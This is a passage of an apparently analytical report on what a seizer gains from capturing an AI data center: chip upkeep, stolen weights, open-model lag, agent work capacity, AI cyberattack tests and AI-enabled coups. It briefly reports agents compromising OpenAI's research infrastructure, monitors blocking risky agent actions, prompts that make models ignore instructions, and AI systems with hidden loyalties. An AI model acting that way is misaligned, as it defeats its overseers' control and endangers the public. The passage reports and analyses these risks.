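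The greater loss has been access to the next generation of tools. China still can't make processors better than the 7-nanometer generation at scale, and McGuire put it three generations behind the world's leading chipmakers in 2025, compared with two in 2019. He also compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, under which Huawei's best AI chip would fall from about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one in late 2025 to 4 percent by the end of 2027. Its relative power would halve about every 11 months, even though Huawei keeps designing new chips.

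Several proposals would end or restrict the remaining servicing. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would name five Chinese companies, including YMTC and SMIC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the government would by default deny licenses to sell them equipment, spare parts or technical support, including for machines they already have. Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own to their companies. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reads the bill as barring ASML from providing maintenance, software updates or parts for its machines in China. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* also recommends restricting that servicing.

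As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also had serious concerns.

McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML. If he is right, YMTC's recovery greatly understates the effect of a complete cutoff, since YMTC relies on imported lithography too. But he supports the servicing ban, and nobody has tested his prediction. Critics quoted by IO+ think Chinese engineers would take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues instead that continued servicing speeds up China's own toolmaking.

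Copying the machines would take a long time. Chiu cites a count of 343 DUV machines used for advanced chips in China. The Russian technology site CNews, citing The Information, reports that Chinese companies plan to build five of their own in 2026 and 20 in 2027. At 20 a year, replacing all 343 would take about 17 years, though production would presumably grow. Chiu says the Chinese machines are not yet ready for production.

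### Applying the cases to AI chips

The two cases differ from each other and from a seized data center in ways that affect how much they can tell a seizer.

| | Iran's F-14s | China's chipmaking tools | Seized AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the holder got the equipment | Purchase | Purchase | Force or decree |
| Number of units | 79 | 343 DUV machines, many other tools | Often tens of thousands of chips |
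| Support lost | All official American support | American support at advanced fabs | Probably all of Nvidia's, for a foreign seizer |
| Possible additions | None of the same type | New foreign and Chinese tools | Smuggled or Chinese chips |

Both cases suggest that manufacturers' warnings about losing their support are too pessimistic. Iranian mechanics and Chinese engineers kept complicated machines working for years, much as the Shenzhen workshops do with Nvidia's chips. But Iran and China couldn't keep up with the newest equipment.

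Chips should be easier to keep running than fighters or lithography machines. An F-14's jet engines, hydraulics and swing wings all wear with use, and a missing part worth a few hundred dollars can ground the aircraft. A GPU has no moving parts, although the fans and pumps that cool it do, and a site with 100,000 identical chips can lose one without much trouble. Spare chips are also more plentiful. Grumman built only about 700 F-14s, so Iran's supply of parts shrank when the U.S. Navy destroyed its own F-14s. Nvidia has sold millions of chips of the H100's generation, and used ones should become easier to find as data centers retire them.

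The newest racks, with their shared cooling, are more like the F-14. Chipmaking tools better illustrate another problem, dependence on outside experts. Toolmakers station engineers at their customers' fabs because the process needs constant adjustment. An inference service needs much less of this support, but a large training run can need several companies to diagnose a single fault, as the Lablup cluster's did.

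The F-14 comparison is most misleading about obsolescence. The U.S. Navy was still flying the aircraft 27 years after Iran lost American support, and much of the Iraqi air force was flying older designs, so an F-14 that could take off in 1985 was still one of the best fighters in the region. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rates, the world's installed compute would grow between six and fifteen times in 27 months. A seized site might run as reliably as Iran's best aircraft and still lose most of its importance in that time.

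Whoever seizes a data center for a fixed purpose, such as running a finished model for government offices, is in a position like Iran's. If they are trying to build the best model in the world, their position is like Huawei's but worse, because Huawei can at least make new chips.

Both holders also had advantages that a seizer might lack. Iran's crews had trained on the F-14 before the cutoff, and its mechanics had worked beside Americans. YMTC had years of help from American engineers before they left. The House committee estimates that the Chinese state has put about $100 billion into the chip industry through its three rounds of national investment funds. China could also prepare for the next restriction. It bought 90 DUV machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire.

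China is also a customer that suppliers are reluctant to lose. The House committee found that China provided 39 percent of the five toolmakers' revenue in 2024, and IO+ reports that Beijing adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A rich host government could imitate some of this by training its own technicians, stockpiling parts and threatening a supplier's other business before it seized anything. An invader or a faction would have to start with whatever was in the building and the staff who stayed.

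For that kind of seizer, the most relevant evidence is what happened right after each cutoff, but both records are thinnest there. Nineteen months after its revolution, Iran flew 60 F-14s, but it had inherited the aircraft intact, with crews who knew them. YMTC seems to have struggled for at least several months before it recovered. A fab that recovers in two years still has a long working life left, whereas an AI site whose yearly value halves every year would lose three quarters of its total value in that time.

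## The model weights on site and the loss of updates

The model weights at a captured site need none of the repairs that Iran's mechanics and YMTC's engineers had to improvise, because weights are a file and files don't wear out. A model from 2026 will give answers of the same quality in 2036 on any machine that can run it. Anyone who can read the file can also copy it. A seizer that returned the building after a week under diplomatic pressure could still keep a copy of the weights.

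Unlike the owner of seized chips, a developer whose weights are seized still has its own copies and can go on serving customers from other sites. But it loses its exclusive hold on the model and its control over who uses it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a similar loss in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor their use, ban a user or withdraw the model. A developer whose weights were stolen would have just as little control over how the thief used them.

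The weights may not belong to the data center's owner either. G42 may own many of the chips in Abu Dhabi, but the American companies renting them would own their models. Those companies can choose which models to keep there, and with some warning they could delete their files before a seizure, though the chips would remain.

### Where the weights are and who can read them

A site needs a model's weights on its machines to train or run the model. A training site also holds unfinished versions, training data and the developer's code, while a site that only answers users' questions needs just the finished model and the software to run it. Brookings also describes sites where a developer runs models for its own research, and treats this work as part of frontier development along with training. These sites might hold models that the public has never used.

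Training can happen almost anywhere, but services that need quick answers work better near their users, so a foreign site that serves local customers is more likely to hold models already on sale. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so copies are presumably in many data centers. But a site that rents out its chips for other work may hold no frontier model.

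A weight file's size is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Amazon Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks first among American open-weight models, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte per parameter or 2.2 terabytes at two. Leading developers generally don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but even a model ten times as large as Ergo would fit on a single high-capacity data center drive.

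Encryption can stop a seizer from using the file by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the developer encrypts the weights, keeps the keys in another country and stops releasing them after a seizure, the seizer holds unreadable data.

Breaking the encryption mathematically is not a realistic alternative. For 2048-bit RSA, which banks rely on, it would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Rumors in November 2026 that an AI model had broken RSA were false. Anthropic had found a theoretical weakness in newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

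Governments worry that someone could store encrypted data today and read it years later with better computers. Model weights are a poor target for this, because a decade-old model would have little value, and a thief would lose most of the advantage after even a one-year delay. But physical possession of the machines weakens protections such as encryption, so a developer can't assume that encrypted weights will stay unreadable.

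### How quickly a frozen model loses rank

If the seizer can read the weights but gets no new versions, the model keeps the abilities it had on the day of the seizure. If it could translate a contract or find a bug then, it can still do so three years later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such a model to fall behind, and they are right that its rank among competing models will drop.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score, so it can measure how models lose rank. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since it lost first place in early 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the median leader has held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The table uses Epoch AI's list of record holders to show how far each had fallen behind by June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5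 took the lead.

| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Points behind by June 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 61 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 42 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 23 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 56 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 28 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 49 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |

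Losing first place means little in itself, because each new leader in the table beat the previous one by between 0.3 and 3.2 points, and Epoch's margin of error for a recent model is about 3 points in either direction. But the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seizer who took the best model in the world and never updated it would be 8 points behind after about seven months, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

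The index doesn't measure a model's monetary value. A customer who needs the best available coding model may stop paying for one that is 8 points behind, while someone summarizing documents may not notice the difference. The one-year half-life used for aging models in the earlier calculation is therefore still an assumption, and it would fit the first customer better than the second.

Updates also lower costs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November 2026, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. Version 5.2 costs 20 percent less than 5.1, and Anthropic says it writes up to 30 percent faster. Whoever seized a data center with only the September version would probably get less work from the same chips, although price cuts can also reflect competition.

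Frontier progress could slow, in which case a frozen model would fall behind more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early December 2026 that the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to tighten security and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to only about 1.6 points. A much longer industry-wide pause would matter more.

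### What else stops with the updates

Paying customers also use frozen models. Developers mostly improve their products by releasing new models, and many businesses stay on an old version because they have tested it. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027. AISI lists permanence as a benefit of open-weight models, since no provider can change or withdraw them. A government office that uses a stolen model for a settled task might therefore see no decline in results for years.

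The model's knowledge does go out of date. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, five months before its release. If the data center were seized on the release date, the model's knowledge would be 17 months old a year later. The operator can make up for much of this by giving the model recent documents with each question. Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, but someone has to choose the documents and build a system to search them.

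Losing access to fixes is a more serious problem for a seizer with capable enemies. Users regularly find prompts that make a model ignore its instructions or give wrong answers, and developers respond by training new versions or adding filters. The seizer's copy would keep its faults, and the developer would have an identical copy to study. A government working with the developer could look for inputs that make the model fail, then use them against a military or intelligence system that depends on it. The seizer could add its own filters, but its staff would have to find the faults first.

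The software around the model also needs fixes, and AI has shortened the time available to install them. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A seizer can still download fixes for public software and install them on a site with no internet connection. It can't get fixes for the developer's private software, but attackers couldn't learn from those fixes either, because they aren't published.

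The developer also supplies tools around the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 with Claude Code, a program that lets the model write and run software, and its cloud service handles the many requests this produces. Some of these tools may run at other sites and stop working after a seizure. Open programs can replace some of them, but a closed model may have an unusual design that public software doesn't support. Someone who seized a working site would at least have the installed software, which someone with only a copy of the weights would have to write.

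### Open-weight models as a substitute

The wasting-asset argument wrongly assumes that a seizer can get new models only from the developer that has cut it off. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and several American companies publish open-weight models that anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 4 both became available in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

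Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The six-month estimate fits better with the average score gap of 8 points, since the frontier takes about seven months to rise that much.

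AISI tested cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and it warns against applying either result to other abilities. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

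Later measurements give a similar range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. In October, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills. Raschka's December 3 comparison uses an index by the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Comparison | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
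|---|---|---|
| Average of many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber tasks, UK government tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch's index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | At its release on November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open model | At its release on December 1, 2026 | 175 days |

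Kimi's figure is low partly because Raschka measured it on the day the weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared, and it will keep growing by a day each day until one does.

The true gap may be wider than these figures suggest. Open developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests, so their scores drop on private ones. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as wide as public benchmarks suggest, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers often use outside companies to host open models, which can make the models perform worse.

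Benchmarks also don't show whether people can do useful work with the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

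The open-weight lag limits how long stolen weights are worth more than a free download. If open models take L months to match a closed model and the stolen one is already a months old, the thief's exclusive advantage lasts about

L − a months.

With releases ten to twelve weeks apart, a developer's newest model is on average a little over a month old. A seizer would therefore have an advantage for about three months if the lag is four months, and about six if it is seven. If it had taken Claude Fable 5.1 on its release in September 2026, the advantage would have lasted 64 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. After that, the stolen model would still work as well as before, but anyone could have downloaded one with a similar score.

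The same developments make the captured chips more useful. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each could hold Amazon Ergo's weights at one byte per parameter, with little room left for working data. A site with 100,000 H100s could run thousands of copies. Open models may also need less computing. In AISI's tests, a task that cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, although these are list prices and include any profit the companies make.

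Open models also limit how far the seizer falls behind. The table assumes that the seizer starts with the best closed model, that the frontier rises 14 points a year and that open models stay 8 points behind it.

| Time since the seizure | Points behind, keeping the stolen model | Points behind, switching to open models when they are better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 7 |
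| 1 year | 14 | 8 |
| 2 years | 28 | 8 |

Contrary to the earlier illustration, then, aging models shouldn't halve the site's value year after year. The value would drop over the first seven months or so and then depend mostly on the chips. That helps a seizer who wants a good model for its own use, but it doesn't give the seizer an edge over rivals, who can download the same models and may have more and better chips to run them on.

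### Unreleased models and open developers who stop publishing

All of these lags are between open models and closed models that the public can use, or at least that outsiders have tested. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that they may reach a given score earlier with private ones. Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to find its encryption result. If a captured research site held a model like that, the seizer's advantage would last longer by the number of months the model was ahead of the developer's public products, which outsiders can't know.

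Someone who stole weights just after a sudden jump in ability might keep an advantage over open models for much longer than the usual four-to-seven-month lag. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber skills in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that the lag, which it measured against earlier models, doesn't predict how quickly open models will match those two. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cyber and biology safeguards than Fable 5.2, only to organizations that it has verified or that use its enterprise security product. Seizing a site that served Mythos 5.2 could give the seizer access that Anthropic would have refused.

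Developers could also stop releasing open models. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it sold Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen4-Max in November 2026 only as services. A company has more to gain from charging for its best model once it catches up with the leaders. Governments may restrict open models too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

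Other companies have moved the opposite way. Mozilla notes that a major American developer returned to publishing weights that summer. Nvidia and Reflection, an American start-up, also released open models that companies can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The seizer needs only one strong open developer to keep releasing models, and so far developers in several countries have. If they all stopped, nobody could recall the models already published, but the seizer would again fall behind as fast as the frontier advances.

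### Improving the weights without the developer

A seizer could also train the captured model further. Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which uses most of the computing power. In the second, developers train the resulting base model on smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks and reward it for correct results.

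DeepSeek's models show how much the second stage can add. The company built its R1 reasoning model from DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. On Epoch's index, V3 scored 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142, a gain equal to nearly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Epoch estimates that the total computation rose by about a fifth, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could do the extra 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

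The whole job would take far longer than three days. That estimate leaves out failed experiments, which probably used much more computing than the final run, and the months that DeepSeek's researchers spent finding a method that worked. They were also improving their own model with their own code. R1 gained so much partly because V3 had not yet had extensive training in step-by-step reasoning. A frontier model captured in late 2026 would already have had much of this training, so a similar effort would probably add less.

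Data is a bigger obstacle to updating the model than computing power. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of tasks with reliable ways to check the answers, such as programming problems with tests. Refreshing the model's knowledge takes large amounts of recent, cleaned-up text. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open model releases came with a full account of its training data. A seizer that took a training site might find the developer's data and code on its disks, if it could read them. At a site that only served users, it would find neither, and the weights there might be a compressed copy that is harder to train further.

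Modest improvements take much less. Ramp, a financial software company, and EY, an accounting firm, are already training Nvidia's open models on financial documents, according to PYMNTS. A ministry with a few competent engineers could probably do the same with its own files, in its own language. This training makes a model better at one kind of work but may make it worse at others, so someone has to test it carefully. The Ramp and EY projects aren't evidence that a ministry could keep up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

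An ambitious seizer would also be competing with the open developers. Suppose the best open model is G points behind the stolen one, and open models improve by r points a year while the seizer improves the stolen model by s. The open model catches up after

t = G / (r − s) years.

With G at 8 points and r at 14, a seizer who makes no improvements has about seven months before an open model catches up. If it improves the model at half the open developers' pace, it has about 14 months. One improvement as large as R1's, made soon after the seizure, would give it nearly 15 months. To stay ahead permanently, the seizer's team would have to improve its model as fast as the best open developers do theirs. A government with a team that good could have started from an open model instead, only about seven months further back.

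## What a short period of control could achieve

A data center that ages, breaks down and falls behind could still be worth seizing if a single use of it gives the seizer a lasting advantage before it loses much value. The dictatorship Aschenbrenner describes would gain such an advantage if it built AGI on captured machines.

If the yearly value of a seized site has a half-life of one year, it falls 5.6 percent in a month. A seizer who had finished the job by then could abandon the site because they would no longer need it.

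The comparison also depends on how much capacity the seizer has to spare. If the site starts at a capacity v(0), and the job needs at least m, the site stays good enough for

D = H × log₂(v(0) / m).

| Half-life | 10% more than the job needs | 1.5 times what it needs | Twice what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 1.7 months | 7 months | 12 months |
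| 36 months | 5 months | 21 months | 36 months |

The top row fits a seizer whose aim depends on its share of the world's computing power, and the bottom row matches the fall in H100 rents between 2023 and late 2025. A seizer with a small margin in a race could have only a month. The time it spends getting the site running counts too, so a six-month outage like the one after the Iranian strikes would use up most of the time that even a twofold margin allows in the top row.

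Rivals' progress doesn't matter to a seizer that only wants a fixed amount of computing done, and few of its chips would fail in a month.

### How much work a month buys

The usual way to show the scale of a month's use is to count AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps using software tools. The number of agents a site can run at once is

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per agent.

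A site with 100,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens per second, could run 2 million agents that each use 50 tokens per second. In thirty days, those agents would do about 164,000 agent-years of work.

The last two inputs are guesses, and developers generally don't publish the throughput of their closed models. A recent test gives a better idea of how many tokens an agent uses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a median run of 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens per second. At that rate, the same site could run only about 76,000 agents, which would do 6,200 agent-years of work in a month.

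That estimate may be too low. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, which takes much less computation than writing new text. If the 73.1 million tokens include this rereading, the site could run more agents. Prices offer a check that doesn't depend on the throughput guess. Each run cost $168, or about $11 an hour, which is what 1.6 B200s rented for in September 2026. At that rate, 100,000 B200s would support about 62,000 agents, or somewhat more if the $168 includes a profit.

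For comparison, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. The seized site could run two or three times as many by the lower estimates and 67 times as many, or about 2 million, by the higher one. Nobody has publicly shown that 2 million agents can work usefully on one project.

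An agent-year also differs from a human work-year. An agent can work all 8,760 hours of a year, while a person works about 2,000, so by hours alone 164,000 agent-years would equal about 720,000 work-years. But an agent often accomplishes less in an hour, because someone has to set the task, check the result and correct the agent when it goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

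Adding agents also stops helping once the remaining work has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a project can't be split up, n agents speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n).

If 5 percent of a project must be done in sequence, even 2 million agents can't finish it more than 20 times faster than one agent could. Some steps also depend on events in the outside world. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that no amount of intelligence can make an election happen sooner than a constitution allows.

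Large numbers of agents also need supervision. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the roughly one billion agent decisions it analyzed from August. If 2 million agents acted as often and as riskily as Anthropic's 30,000, a seizer would have to stop about 1.4 million actions in a month. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training tasks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A seizer in a hurry would have weaker controls and fewer people who understood the system.

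### Attacks on computer networks

The clearest evidence for what a short period of control could do comes from cybersecurity. AISI measures how well models can attack simulated company networks on their own. The first network, The Last Ones, has around 20 machines. An attack on it involves 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the results for this network and a second one, Cooling Tower. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a network it had hardened without planting any route to success.

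| Simulated network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run, median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run, median 15.4 hours and $168 |

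AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That may be the time for its first or fastest run, since the median was three times as long.

Even the longer time fits easily into a month, and a seizer would need very little of the site. If each run used the same number of tokens, 10,000 attacks would cost about $1.7 million and occupy 13 percent of the 100,000-chip site for 15 hours. Someone who can get an equally capable model without its safeguards could rent that much computing power, so the weights would be worth far more to an attacker than the building. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows how much the choice of model matters. The seizer's advantage would also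 be brief if open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months, and any attacker might then have a comparable model in the first half of 2027.

AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling," because it thought the two models' abilities probably exceeded what it had measured. But real targets would be harder. AISI had turned off some of the network's standard protections, along with the models' safeguards, which a seizer might also manage to turn off. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and nobody was defending it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade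 a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Getting into a network is also much easier than gaining a lasting advantage from it. A victim that keeps tested backups can usually rebuild its systems. Haigh advises British organizations to be ready to isolate compromised systems and recover them while critical services keep running. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, and all three are still functioning. The attackers may not have been trying to cripple them, so this is weak evidence that a determined campaign would fail.

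An attacker who briefly controlled a data center could do more lasting harm by stealing secrets, which nobody can take back, or by damaging physical equipment that takes months to replace. The Last Ones, a simulated attack, ends with the model reaching a protected database, but a simulation can't show how much lasting harm a real victim would suffer. An attack would be most useful in support of another operation, such as an invasion already under way, when a few days of confusion could matter more than permanent damage.

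### Automated AI research

A seizer might instead use the site to improve AI itself, hoping that a few months of rapid progress would put it permanently ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes highly automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise, though the experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely it was.

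Agents already do much of this work, according to the laboratories. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised. People were still involved in every area Anthropic measured.

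IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built its index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal records and having Claude investigate how much of each task AI was doing. A separate Claude model then assigned the ratings. The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than the rise since February, which is too large to dismiss as a measurement error. In OpenAI's data, agents also do very little high-level planning, and a seizer who had lost the original researchers would need someone to do it.

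Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this kind of progress would feed on itself. Better models speed up research, research produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better models. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. That happens to be the situation of a seizer who can't buy chips or recruit researchers. Their condition is

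a × b × c > 1,

where a is the return to research, b is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

They put a at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. So b would have to exceed 1/6.5, or 15 percent more research effort per point. To estimate the actual figure, they took Anthropic engineers' claim that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point added

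4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent.

By this estimate, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The real gain may be much smaller, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, which would mean a gain of less than 3 percent per point. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

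Their numbers also suggest how fast a seizer could move without it. Tripling algorithmic efficiency would add 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points a year. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, because developers also train on more and more computing power. So a seizer whose researchers matched those of a leading developer would still improve only half as fast once it had no more chips to add. (The split is rough. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another 9 or 10 points by the same formula, slightly more than the index has recorded.)

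Suppose the seizer starts level with the best developer and wants to be 8 points ahead after three months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier would gain 3.5 points in that time, so the seizer would have to gain 11.5. Its algorithms would have to become nearly six times as efficient, which is more than six times the usual rate of progress. In a 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of even a threefold acceleration in effective computing power by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave 8 percent.

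A shortage of chips would also limit the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Chips that are running agents can't also test the agents' ideas, so the seizer couldn't run 2 million agents and a serious experimental program at the same site. Many past improvements in algorithms have also helped mainly in very large training runs, so a site that stops growing would eventually stop benefiting from new ones.

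A shorter burst of progress is more plausible. Agents are best at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making software run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" on such problems, which end when the easy improvements run out. A program already running at half its maximum possible speed, for example, can only double in speed. A spurt might give a seizer a noticeably cheaper or faster model within weeks, but rivals running the same agents on the same problems would probably find many of the same improvements.

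### Taking power at home

A faction or government might also want a data center in order to gain control of its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to do this. It treats the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

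According to *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and officials to run the government, and those people can refuse. AI that could replace them would remove this check on their rulers' power. Plotters might openly make an AI workforce loyal to one leader, or hide such loyalty inside a system that others trusted. They might also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense, and build up their power until they could stage a coup.

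The first two of these routes require preparation, since plotters need time to train a model to be loyal to them and to get it into the army and the civil service. A group that had just seized a data center would have a model that someone else had trained and that was not connected to the institutions the group wanted to control. The third route is closer to a seizure, but power builds up gradually, so the chips would age and people in the country would have time to notice.

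The people best placed to carry out such a coup would have little reason to seize a data center. A company's leaders already control their models, and a head of state could probably get access through a contract or a national security order. Seizing a site openly would also warn everyone else. Captured computing power might help an army faction with propaganda, surveillance or disrupting communications during an ordinary coup, but the faction would still depend mainly on its soldiers.

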